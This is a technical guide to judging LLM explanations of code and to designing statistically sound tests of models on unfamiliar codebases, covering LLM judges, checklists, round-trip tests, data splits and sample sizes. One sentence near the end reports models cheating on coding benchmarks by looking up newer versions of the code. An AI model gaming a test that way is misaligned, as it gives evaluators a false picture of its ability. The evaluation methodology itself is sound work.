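When an agent has a step limit, its accuracy may depend as much on that limit as on the model's understanding. Reporting the number of actions and tokens alongside accuracy shows whether the agent found an answer after a short search or a long one. These counts also help a company estimate what the agent will cost to run on private code, where familiar names are less likely to shorten the search.

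## How to judge an explanation when no reference text fits

Existing comments are a poor standard for judging explanations of an unfamiliar codebase. There may be few of them, and a correct explanation that doesn't match the team's style can score as low as an incorrect one.

The comments may also be poor explanations. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had nine people rate summaries of long Java and Python functions from 1 to 5. On content adequacy, which concerns the information in a summary, the Java developers' summaries averaged 2.97 and GPT-4-turbo's 4.68. A metric based on similarity to the developers' text would give many of the better summaries low scores.

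The function below belongs to an imaginary billing system, in which each invoice has a `due` date and a `paid` flag.

```python
def unpaid_invoices(invoices, today):
    return [i for i in invoices if i["due"] < today]
```

A model explains it as "Returns the invoices that have not been paid." The code never checks `paid`, so it returns every invoice whose due date has passed, including those already paid. The explanation sounds right because it paraphrases the function's name.

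That explanation is incorrect, but a correct explanation can still be bad. "Compares dates and returns a list" is true but leaves out which invoices are in the list. An explanation also has to fit its purpose. An accountant asking why a customer got a reminder for a paid bill needs to know that the function doesn't check whether bills are paid, while a programmer may only need to know what it returns. An evaluator should score correctness, completeness, fit to purpose and style separately, since a clearer instruction can often fix the last two but not a misreading of the code.

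### Similarity to a reference

According to Farjana and colleagues, most studies of prompting for code summarisation rely on word-matching metrics such as BLEU. Suppose the billing team had described the function as "Returns the invoices that are past their due date." Four of the eight words in the wrong explanation appear in this reference. "Lists bills whose payment deadline has already passed" is correct but shares no words with the reference. Vector-based metrics, such as the CodeBERT similarity in the 2023 study, can match related words such as "bills" and "invoices". But unpaid and overdue invoices are related too, so the wrong explanation would probably still score well.

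In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) tested such metrics on explanations of about 2,000 Python and Java functions. They had ChatGPT write long explanations, each with at least one deliberate error. Language models then rated each explanation's factual consistency, and three people corrected the ratings.

For Python, the average correlation with these ratings was 0.02 for BLEU and below 0.01 for BERTScore, a vector-based metric. For Java, it was 0.07 for BLEU and 0.15 for BERTScore. SIDE, which compares an explanation with the code itself and needs no reference, did no better overall, at −0.05 for Python and 0.03 for Java. This is a hard test for similarity metrics because a single false sentence, the kind of error an evaluator needs to find, changes only a small part of a long text.

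### LLM judges

An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, usually gets the code, the explanation, a definition of the quality to rate and a scale. Crupi and colleagues compared several judges' ratings of 1,163 summaries with the median of three people's ratings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. On content adequacy, judges from the CodeLlama family, with up to 34 billion parameters, agreed with the human ratings no better than chance, while GPT-4-turbo agreed much more closely.

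*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models the same summaries and prompt. Its human baseline compares each person's ratings with the median of the other two people's. The table shows agreement on content adequacy.

| Judge | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| One person, compared with the other two | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
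| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The newer models were no better overall than GPT-4-turbo, and all four fell well short of the human baseline. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the gap, because even on summaries that all three people rated the same, the newer models' alpha was only 0.52 to 0.68.

GPT-4-turbo's lead over people on disputed summaries doesn't mean that it settles disputes better than they do. Where all three people's ratings differed, its agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the human baseline was close to zero. But selecting summaries because people disagree about them automatically lowers human agreement. He and colleagues checked this by treating one person as the judge and using only the other two people's ratings to decide which summaries were disputed, and that person showed a similar lead.

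A judge that is unreliable on single summaries may still rank models fairly well. Crupi and colleagues compared summaries from five models and the original developers. GPT-4-turbo ranked these six sources in the same order as people did for the content adequacy of Java summaries, except that it swapped the bottom two. Its errors would matter more when two models are close in quality.

The judge's prompt also affects the scores. When Bae and colleagues ran G-Eval, an established judging method, with three prompts, agreement among the scores was 0.68 for Python but only 0.40 for Java. CODERPE, a method described in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), has the judge play several roles, such as code reviewer and system analyst. In the ReFEree tests, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.39 for Python and 0.40 for Java, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for a plain judge.

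A judge that sees the billing function has enough information to reject the wrong explanation, but may still accept it. Crupi and colleagues also asked judges whether a function did what its description said, which is nearly the same task. GPT-4-turbo accepted about half of the incorrect functions. Current models would probably do better on a function as short as the billing function.

ReFEree is itself a judging method, and it works through an explanation sentence by sentence. A language model checks each sentence for wrong names, wrong types, wrong behaviour and claims that the code doesn't support. The score is the share of checks that the explanation passes:

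$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{checks passed}}{4 \times \text{number of sentences}}$$

ReFEree's correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, compared with 0.40 and 0.41 for G-Eval. The test may have favoured ReFEree, because the planted errors followed the same four categories. The list of failed checks is more useful than the score. A five-sentence explanation with one false claim about behaviour can pass 19 of its 20 checks and score 0.95, even if the reader relies on that claim. The method doesn't measure completeness, so an explanation that says only "Returns a list" would get a perfect score.

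### Checklists from accepted answers

A checklist names the facts a good explanation must contain, so it covers completeness as well as correctness. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used checklists for 500 questions about 50 public projects. The questions come from GitHub Discussions, where developers ask how a project works, and each had an accepted answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each answer into one to four facts worth nine points in total, with a tenth point for clarity. Each fact has a fixed set of possible scores, such as 4, 2 or 0, and the judge must write down its reasons before choosing a score.

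For the billing function, a checklist might give six points for "returns invoices whose due date has passed," three for "includes paid invoices," and one for clarity. The wrong explanation would earn only the point for clarity.

Checklists made the scores more repeatable. Over five runs, the standard deviation of a model's score was 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points with a checklist, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 when the judge rated five general qualities. In one case, the judge used the general ratings to score the same answer twice and gave it 50% and then 90%, because it treated one claim as a contradiction the first time and as a useful elaboration the second. With the checklist, the judge found in all five runs that the answer had left out one of two solutions.

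Scoring clarity separately also shows when a model writes better than it understands. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of the 20 models, 62.7%, but it scored 84.7% for clarity and only 60.3% for facts. In one failure, a user had asked for a setting to change where a program saves its logs, and GPT-5.2 explained how to add one. The user wanted to avoid a Windows error that a new location wouldn't fix, so the answer earned no points for the cause or the solution.

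Yang and colleagues show that their scores are repeatable, but they do not show that the scores agree with people's scores. Repeatability is not enough, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. A checklist based on the accepted answer also gives no credit for correct points that the answer omits.

If a private codebase has no accepted answers, its maintainers have to write or approve the facts. Even with public answers, people had to do much of the work. Experts rejected more than half of the 1,107 questions that had passed the automatic filters. But listing facts is quicker than writing full reference explanations, and the score doesn't depend on matching anyone's style.

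### Rebuilding the code from the explanation

If an explanation is correct and complete, someone should be able to rewrite the code from it, which is how *Remember Your Trace* tests documentation. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had already used this idea to test one model in both directions. The model describes a piece of code, then rebuilds it from the description and the surrounding code, and the evaluator runs the project's tests on the result. If *x* is the original code, *M* produces a description *y*, and *M*⁻¹ produces the rebuilt code *x̂*, the round-trip score is

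$$\text{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\right]\right]$$

where sim is 1 if the rebuilt code passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

The model may guess the missing code without a description, so Allamanis and colleagues repeated the test with the uninformative comment "TODO: Implement" and subtracted that score from the original one to get what they call the lift. DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 40.2% on HumanEval with a lift of 30.4 points, so it rebuilt about 10% of the functions without a description. The team also capped descriptions at 128 characters so that a model couldn't gain by writing more.

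The lift helps detect explanations that only paraphrase a name. If `unpaid_invoices` really returned unpaid invoices, the model's explanation would pass the round trip but add almost no lift, because the name alone would be enough to rebuild the function. Since the function is misnamed, code rebuilt from the explanation would select invoices by their `paid` flag and fail any test that includes a paid, overdue invoice.

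Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, generate inputs automatically, so they don't need existing tests. They score an explanation by the share of inputs for which the original and rebuilt code give the same output. That score depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose half of all invoices are paid and half are overdue, independently of each other, so the two versions of the billing function treat half of the invoices the same way. The wrong explanation would then score 0.5 on lists of one invoice but only about 0.03 on lists of five, because the outputs would match only when both versions treated all five invoices the same way.

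The evidence that the round-trip score agrees with people is strong but comes from a small test. Dristi and Dwyer each compared pairs of explanations of the same function and kept the 84 pairs for which they agreed on which was more correct. The explanation they chose had the higher round-trip score in 96% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.8, working as an ordinary judge, preferred the same explanation as they did in 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%. Ties counted as misses, which may have lowered the models' results if they often gave both explanations full marks. Leaving out the pairs on which Dristi and Dwyer disagreed probably also made the test easier. Allamanis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between round-trip scores and models' ability to write code from human-written descriptions, but they did not compare the scores with ratings of explanations.

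A round-trip test can pass a bad explanation, because one that restates the code line by line is easy to turn back into code even if it is useless to the accountant. Dristi and Dwyer found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote such explanations. The test can also fail a good explanation if the model rebuilding the code doesn't know the project's own functions, and it requires code that the evaluator can run.

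The round-trip score also doesn't measure whether an explanation suits its purpose. When Dristi and Dwyer had other models use explanations for various tasks, the score correlated at 0.59 with success at writing a faster, working version of the function, but at only 0.06 with success at finding equivalent code in another language. Explanations with less implementation detail worked better for that search (0.18) and worse for writing tests (−0.21).

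### Prediction and comprehension tests

In a prediction test, a reader gets only the explanation and some inputs, and predicts the outputs. The evaluator runs the function to get the right answers. Suppose today is 1 April, invoice A was due on 1 March and is paid, and invoice B is due on 1 May and is unpaid. Someone who trusts the wrong explanation will predict B, but the function returns A. An overdue, unpaid invoice wouldn't expose the error, so the evaluator has to choose inputs on which plausible misreadings give different results. The evaluator should also hide the function's name, or the reader may use it instead of the explanation to predict the outputs.

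Dristi and Dwyer ran a similar test. They gave three models a function's signature, which includes its name, and an explanation. Each model then wrote ten assertions, statements of what the function should return for particular inputs. The models' success rate correlated at 0.41 with the round-trip score, 0.09 with BLEU and 0.20 with BLEURT, the best of the similarity metrics. But prediction tests measure only knowledge of behaviour. An explanation of why the billing team ignores payment could help a maintainer without improving any predictions.

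A comprehension test gives developers a realistic task, such as finding out why a customer got a reminder for a paid bill. The evaluator randomly assigns them different explanations, or none, and compares their accuracy and speed. This is the most direct test of whether an explanation helps its intended readers, and it can reveal omissions as well as errors. It is expensive, though, and the results depend on who takes part. Someone who already knows the billing system may answer correctly despite a wrong explanation. Developers who can see the code may notice the error, and the harm would then appear mainly as lost time.

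Asking developers to rate explanations takes less effort, but they may give high ratings to an explanation that has misled them. Ratings also vary between people. Crupi and colleagues chose not to use an existing set of ratings by 226 developers because agreement on content adequacy was low, with an alpha of about 0.2. Their own nine raters, who had detailed guidelines, reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The guidelines may not fully explain the higher agreement, since the older set covered summaries from much weaker systems.

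### When the judge doesn't know the codebase

Suppose the billing function called a helper, `is_open(i, today)`, and the date comparison was in another file. A judge given only the function would see two names that suggest unpaid invoices and would have no evidence against the explanation. A reference answer helps only with the claims it covers. In Zhang and colleagues' repository tests, for example, the judge had a reference answer and a list of key points but not the repository.

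Showing the judge the relevant code helps somewhat. ReFEree looks up the functions, classes and variables that the code uses directly, which would include `is_open`. This raised its correlation with the human ratings from 0.40 to 0.46 for Python and from 0.44 to 0.48 for Java. It leaves out more distant code because that can distract the judge, so it could miss an error if `is_open` called another helper.

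Judges can fail even when no code is missing. Crupi and colleagues attributed 32% of the wrong acceptances they examined to missing context, but their overall findings didn't change when they considered only functions without outside dependencies. GPT-4-turbo also reversed its verdict on 21% of correct Java functions and 36% of correct Python functions after the team rewrote them without changing the code's behavior.

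Letting the judge run code may help more. If it ran `unpaid_invoices` on one paid, overdue invoice, the output would include that invoice, whatever the names suggest. SONAR's results also suggest that running code helps, since its round-trip test outperformed both judges while using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than either.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. He et al. tested two methods that combine several judgements from the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, several agents score an explanation independently and then negotiate, while SE-Jury combines different judging strategies. On a scale where 0 is random scoring and 1 is human agreement, CodeVisionary scored 0.55 and SE-Jury 0.58 for Python content adequacy, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.4-mini alone. But on Java conciseness, SE-Jury scored −0.97, worse than the single model's −0.32. Judges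 from different companies may share fewer mistakes, though a misleading name could still lead all of them to the same one.

Maintainers who know the code should therefore check a sample of the judges' decisions. He et al. recommend human review for contested items. The sample should also include explanations that every judge accepted, because disagreement between judges can't reveal a mistake they all make. If maintainers check 100 randomly chosen accepted explanations and find 8 wrong, the error rate among accepted explanations is probably between about 3% and 13%. Having two maintainers check some of the same explanations shows how often they disagree, which helps the evaluator decide how much agreement to expect from a judge.

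## How to test a model on an unfamiliar codebase

A company can find out how well a model explains the company's own code by testing the model on that code, but a useful test takes planning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has released draft guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), for companies that use models as well as those that build them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft and advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they choose any questions.

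Suppose the company in the billing system example wants a model to answer new maintainers' questions about the code. It could use a general-purpose model as it is or pay to fine-tune one. It might write down the choice, the readers, the code and the smallest improvement worth paying for in one sentence: "We will fine-tune if that raises the average score on new maintainers' questions about the billing system by at least 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1." The company should also test on one fixed version of the code, because an update can make a correct answer wrong.

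### Recording what has shifted

The evaluator then notes how the billing system differs from each set of data that a method relies on. The entries below are invented.

| Source of data | Difference in the code | Difference in the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The business rules are private, but calls to Django are common in public code. | Public explanations come in many lengths and styles. |
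| Public functions for fine-tuning | The projects, organisations and most names are different. | Public descriptions are one sentence long, while maintainers want a paragraph that covers errors. |
| Explained functions from the billing system | The project is the same, but the functions are older. | The style is the same. |

The evaluator has to fill in the pretraining row partly by guessing unless the developer has published the model's pretraining data. The evaluator can check the other two rows by reading a few dozen explanations from each source. That should be enough to notice a length difference as large as the one in the 2023 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues.

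### Drawing the questions

The questions should cover many modules because some will be less familiar to the model than others. Old support tickets and questions from new staff are good starting points. Lyu and colleagues sorted about 1.7 million issues (bug reports and requests) from 3,468 projects into 48 topics, and their test has four to nine questions on each topic. Zhang and colleagues wrote equal numbers of "what", "why", "where" and "how" questions, based on at most two passages of documentation per file.

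In Lyu and colleagues' test, models did consistently well at finding where something happens in the code and worse at explaining why it works that way. A test with too many "where" questions would therefore overstate how useful the model is to maintainers. The company can write equal numbers of "where" and "why" questions, then weight the results by how often maintainers ask each type.

Modules may need weighting too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) simulated small tests drawn from the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Giving every eligible project the same chance of selection, whatever its size, made the average score three to four points lower than the score on all 500 tasks.

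### Keeping training and test code apart

The test must exclude any in-house explanations the company uses for prompting or fine-tuning. The three splits in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* suit different uses.

| Split | How it works | Use it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-project | Shuffle functions from all projects, then divide them. | Filling gaps in a partly documented codebase |
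| Cross-project | Keep whole projects out of the training data. | Starting on a project with no explanations |
| Time-segmented | Train on code from before a certain date and test on later code. | Documenting new code in a project that already has explanations |

The billing company wants help with a system it will keep developing, so it should split its code by date. It could take examples from code written before 2026 and questions from code added since. It should also search the newer code for copies of older code, because an old function pasted into a new file has a recent date. The billing system is also a cross-project test for a method trained on other projects, as long as those projects share no code with it.

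The evaluator needs separate questions for trying out prompts. Otherwise, the winning prompt may just happen to suit the test questions. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, but adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. If the final test has 325 questions, a 75% share for tuning would mean writing another 975. About 50 tuning questions would be more realistic for a company choosing among a few prompts.

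Keeping the final questions private reduces the risk that a later model will train on them. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A company can do the same on a small scale, but each test run sends its questions to the model's provider, so the company should check whether the provider keeps them or trains on them.

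### Measuring exposure

Before comparing methods, the evaluator should ask the model every question without showing it the code. If the code is private, a high score probably means the answers are easy to guess. For example, the question "Why does `unpaid_invoices` ignore the `paid` flag?" gives away the most important fact about the function. The evaluator could ask "Which invoices does `unpaid_invoices` return?" instead.

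For a public codebase, the evaluator can add similar questions about code written after the model's training ended. A much lower closed-book score on the new code would suggest that the model remembers the old code. The two sets should contain the same mix of question types, since some types are easier to guess. In Zhang and colleagues' test, average closed-book scores ranged from 0.479 for "where" questions to 0.536 for "why" questions.

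Lyu and colleagues discarded the questions that models answer well without the code. Doing the same here would make the test harder than the maintainers' everyday work, so the company can keep those questions and report the score with and without them.

A model can also look up answers during the test. NIST has found models cheating on coding benchmarks by looking up newer versions of the code. If the codebase is public, the evaluator should turn off internet access and remove later versions from the project's history.

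### Six ways to use the same model

A fair comparison runs one model in several ways, called arms, and gives every arm the same questions, code access and judge.

| Arm | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A plain request to answer the question |
| Zero-shot with a style instruction | The same request, plus the length, audience and contents wanted |
| Examples from elsewhere | The plain request and ten worked examples from public projects |
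| Examples from the target codebase | The plain request and ten worked examples from the billing system |
| Fine-tuned elsewhere | The plain request, after fine-tuning on public projects |
| Fine-tuned in-house | The plain request, after fine-tuning on the billing system |

The six arms form fifteen pairs, of which these eight are the most informative:

| First arm | Second arm | What the difference isolates |
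|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot with a style instruction | Zero-shot | The part of a convention shift that an instruction can fix |
| Examples from elsewhere | Zero-shot | The help or harm from examples that may not suit the codebase |
| Examples from the target codebase | Examples from elsewhere | The value of examples that match in both code and style |
| Examples from the target codebase | Zero-shot with a style instruction | What examples convey beyond a written description of the style, such as names and libraries |
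| Fine-tuned elsewhere | Zero-shot | Whether training on other projects is worse than no task training, as the 2023 study claimed |
| Fine-tuned elsewhere | Examples from elsewhere | The effect of changing the weights, if both arms use the same examples |
| Fine-tuned in-house | Fine-tuned elsewhere | The effect of where the training data come from |
| Fine-tuned in-house | Examples from the target codebase | The effect of changing the weights when the data suit the task, if both arms use the same examples |

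The style instruction helps separate a convention shift from an input shift. Suppose plain zero-shot answers score badly on the billing system. If those answers were already correct and the instruction raises their scores for completeness and style, the problem was the form of the explanations, which indicates a convention shift. If many answers are still incorrect, the unfamiliar code is a more likely cause. This test is imperfect because an instruction to cover errors may also make the model analyze the code more carefully.

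If examples from elsewhere lower the score, the evaluator can rerun that arm with the same style instruction added. If the score recovers, the model was probably copying the wrong style from the examples. If it doesn't, the content of the examples may be misleading the model, or the model may still be copying their style.

Matching the examples matters only when the aim is to isolate the effect of changing the weights. A company deciding what to buy can give each method as much data as the method can use. NAAIMES draws a similar distinction for prompts. Evaluators should always score models the same way, but they can adapt the prompt to each model to find out what it can do at its best.

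Results can also depend on the wording of the instruction and the order of the examples. When Arakelyan and colleagues tested models on new JavaScript projects, they averaged over several wordings and five orders. They also found that a low-rank adapter did better than full fine-tuning when there were few matching examples. With 32 examples from the same folder, CodeT5 scored 20.93 BLEU with an adapter and 18.31 with full fine-tuning.

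Many projects have too few explanations for in-house fine-tuning. Only 147 of the 15,858 projects in Arakelyan and colleagues' training data had the required minimum of 96 documented functions. Even a company with plenty of explanations can start with the four prompting arms, which need no training, and might find that a style instruction or ten good examples solve the problem.

### Losing less and still being worse

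The company may also want to know which method works better on unfamiliar code. The scores below are invented. The "familiar" codebase is a public project that supplied some of the fine-tuning data, and the test uses functions from that project that were left out of the data.

| Method | Familiar codebase | Billing system | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned elsewhere | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

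Subtracting the fine-tuned score from the zero-shot score gives a gap of −0.14 on the familiar codebase and −0.06 on the billing system. The difference between the two gaps is

$$(0.66 - 0.72) - (0.70 - 0.84) = 0.08$$

The score for zero-shot prompting fell by 0.08 less than the score for fine-tuning, so zero-shot prompting was more robust to the change of codebase. But the fine-tuned model scored 0.06 higher on the billing system. Between these two, the company should pick the fine-tuned model if the improvement is worth the cost.

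The difference between the gaps is more useful for judging other codebases. If a third codebase were so unusual that both losses doubled, zero-shot prompting would score higher, at 0.62 to 0.60. Losses may not grow in proportion like this, but a large difference between the gaps is a reason to test again before using the fine-tuned model on another codebase.

The calculation also assumes that a harder codebase would lower both methods' scores by the same number of points. That may be false, since a method that scores close to zero on every codebase can barely drop. Reporting all four scores lets readers see whether a small drop comes from robustness or from a low starting score.

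### How many questions to ask

Both methods answer the same questions, so the evaluator can subtract one score from the other for each question and average the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting the scores removes much of the variation in difficulty.

If the differences have a standard deviation *s* and the company wants a 95% margin of error *m*, the number of independent questions it needs is

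$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

With *s* = 0.20 and *m* = 0.03, this gives 171 questions.

Questions about the same module are not fully independent. If one method misreads a module's central class, it may get several questions wrong for the same reason. With *g* questions per module and a correlation *ρ* between the score differences within a module, the number of questions has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

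$$1 + (g - 1)\rho$$

For ten questions per module and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the company needs 325 questions. Spreading the questions over more modules reduces the total:

| Questions per module | Questions needed | Modules needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 171 |
| 5 | 240 | 48 |
| 10 | 325 | 33 |
| 20 | 496 | 25 |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.03 between scores on programming tasks from the same project and 0.74 between scores on variants of the same mathematics problem, though correlations between score differences may not be the same. At a correlation of 0.74, a test with ten questions per module would need 1,308 questions. The company could roughly estimate its own correlation from a trial run with several questions from each of at least 15 modules.

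The design effect overstates the number of questions needed when the test includes most of the modules. If the billing system has 40 modules and the test covers 33, only seven untested modules could change the result. Concentrating the questions widens the spread of scores, and Qiu found that predictions of how much it widens were off by 13% to 35% when they left out the share of modules tested.

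A test with a margin of 0.03 may also miss an improvement of 0.03. If the true improvement is exactly that size, the measured one will fall below it about half the time, and the 95% interval will then include zero. To detect the improvement 80% of the time, the company should replace 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84. It then needs 349 independent questions, or 663 in groups of ten. These numbers also depend on the standard deviation. Miller's example, which assumes a standard deviation of about 0.33, needs 969 questions for the same improvement.

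Testing the difference between the gaps requires even more questions, because each codebase adds its own error. If the questions are independent and the standard deviation is the same in both codebases, a margin of 0.03 requires 342 questions per codebase.

### Other sources of error

A model can give different answers to the same question, so averaging the scores of several answers gives a more reliable result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing, which compares the models question by question, reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

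Suppose half of the variance in the billing system's score differences comes from this randomness. Averaging four answers per question would reduce the total variance from 0.04 to 0.025, and the number of independent questions needed from 171 to 107. The maintainers would have fewer questions to write, but the evaluation would require more runs of the model.

Adding questions doesn't remove errors that come from the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied the effects of choices such as which judge to use and how to word its prompt. In tests on safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A paired comparison cancels some of this error if the judge treats both methods alike, but a judge that gives long answers higher scores will favour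 the method that produces them. Rescoring some of the answers with a different judge and a different prompt would show whether the result depends on either.

The usual formulas are also less reliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers and found that standard 95% intervals for 100 questions contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the standard interval has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend Bayesian intervals, or the Wilson interval when the questions are independent. Standard intervals that allow for grouped questions also did badly on small tests, so a company with only a few modules should be suspicious of a narrow margin.

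If the company compares many pairs of arms, at least one difference is likely to look real by chance. Zhang and colleagues made 16 comparisons, so they lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.003. The company can instead choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as clues to the cause. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such paired comparisons that can also account for repeated answers and multiple tests.

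### Why one codebase is not enough for a general claim

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the billing company, that population is every question its maintainers might ask about the billing system. A well-drawn sample of those questions lets the company estimate the model's accuracy on the billing system, but not on codebases in general, because the sample covers only one codebase.

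Suppose fine-tuning's advantage varies between codebases with a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantage on one randomly chosen codebase could then easily be 0.10 above or below the average. Asking 10,000 questions about that codebase would measure the advantage there precisely but would not show how far it is from the average. The evaluator would also need more than one codebase to estimate the standard deviation.

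When Qiu simulated tests of 40 tasks from one project, standard 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score only 83% of the time. Another common method, the cluster bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing projects at random from the test and recalculating the score. With only one project to draw, every recalculation gives the same score, so the interval has no width, and it contained the full-benchmark score 0% of the time.

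A company that wants one model for all its codebases should therefore ask 30 questions about each of ten codebases rather than 300 about one. In the example above, using ten codebases would reduce the margin due to variation between codebases to 0.03–0.04. The result would still apply only to codebases like those in the sample, so testing on ten Python web applications would reveal little about how the model handles an in-house language.

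### Common errors

| Error | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Treating a public repository as unseen | The model scores well without the code, or names files it hasn't opened. Scores are lower on code written after its training ended. |
| Testing on held-out files from a project in the training data | The fine-tuned model repeats existing comments word for word. Its score drops sharply when the evaluator holds out whole projects. |
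| Giving the methods unequal prompts | Answers differ in length between arms, and style scores differ more than correctness scores. The gap shrinks when every arm gets the same instruction. |
| Comparing one model's zero-shot score with another's fine-tuned score | No model has a score in both columns. The ranking may change once someone fills in the missing ones. |
| Ignoring the cost of exploration | Scores are close, but the numbers of actions and tokens are far apart. Some runs stop at the step limit. |

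These signs can have other causes. Newer code may be harder, for example. The model may also have learned from the examples to write longer or shorter answers, and that difference is a result of the test rather than a flaw in it. The evaluator can usually tell whether a suspected cause is responsible by changing it and rerunning the affected arms.

Full records make it easier to find these errors later. NAAIMES advises keeping every input and output, the judge's reasoning, the settings, and the model's version and provider. The provider matters because companies can set different input length limits for the same model, or serve a compressed version that performs worse. NAAIMES also recommends a small trial run before the full test to catch problems such as misread instructions or missing logs.

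Two models with similar scores can also differ greatly in how much they explore. When Chen and colleagues asked questions about undisguised projects, DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored less than three points out of 100 higher than GPT-5.4-mini. But DeepSeek averaged 24 actions per question, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4-mini, and read about ten times as many input tokens. A maintainer waiting for an answer might prefer the model with the slightly lower score. The company should therefore decide before the test how much time and money it will spend on each answer, and set the step limit in every arm to match.
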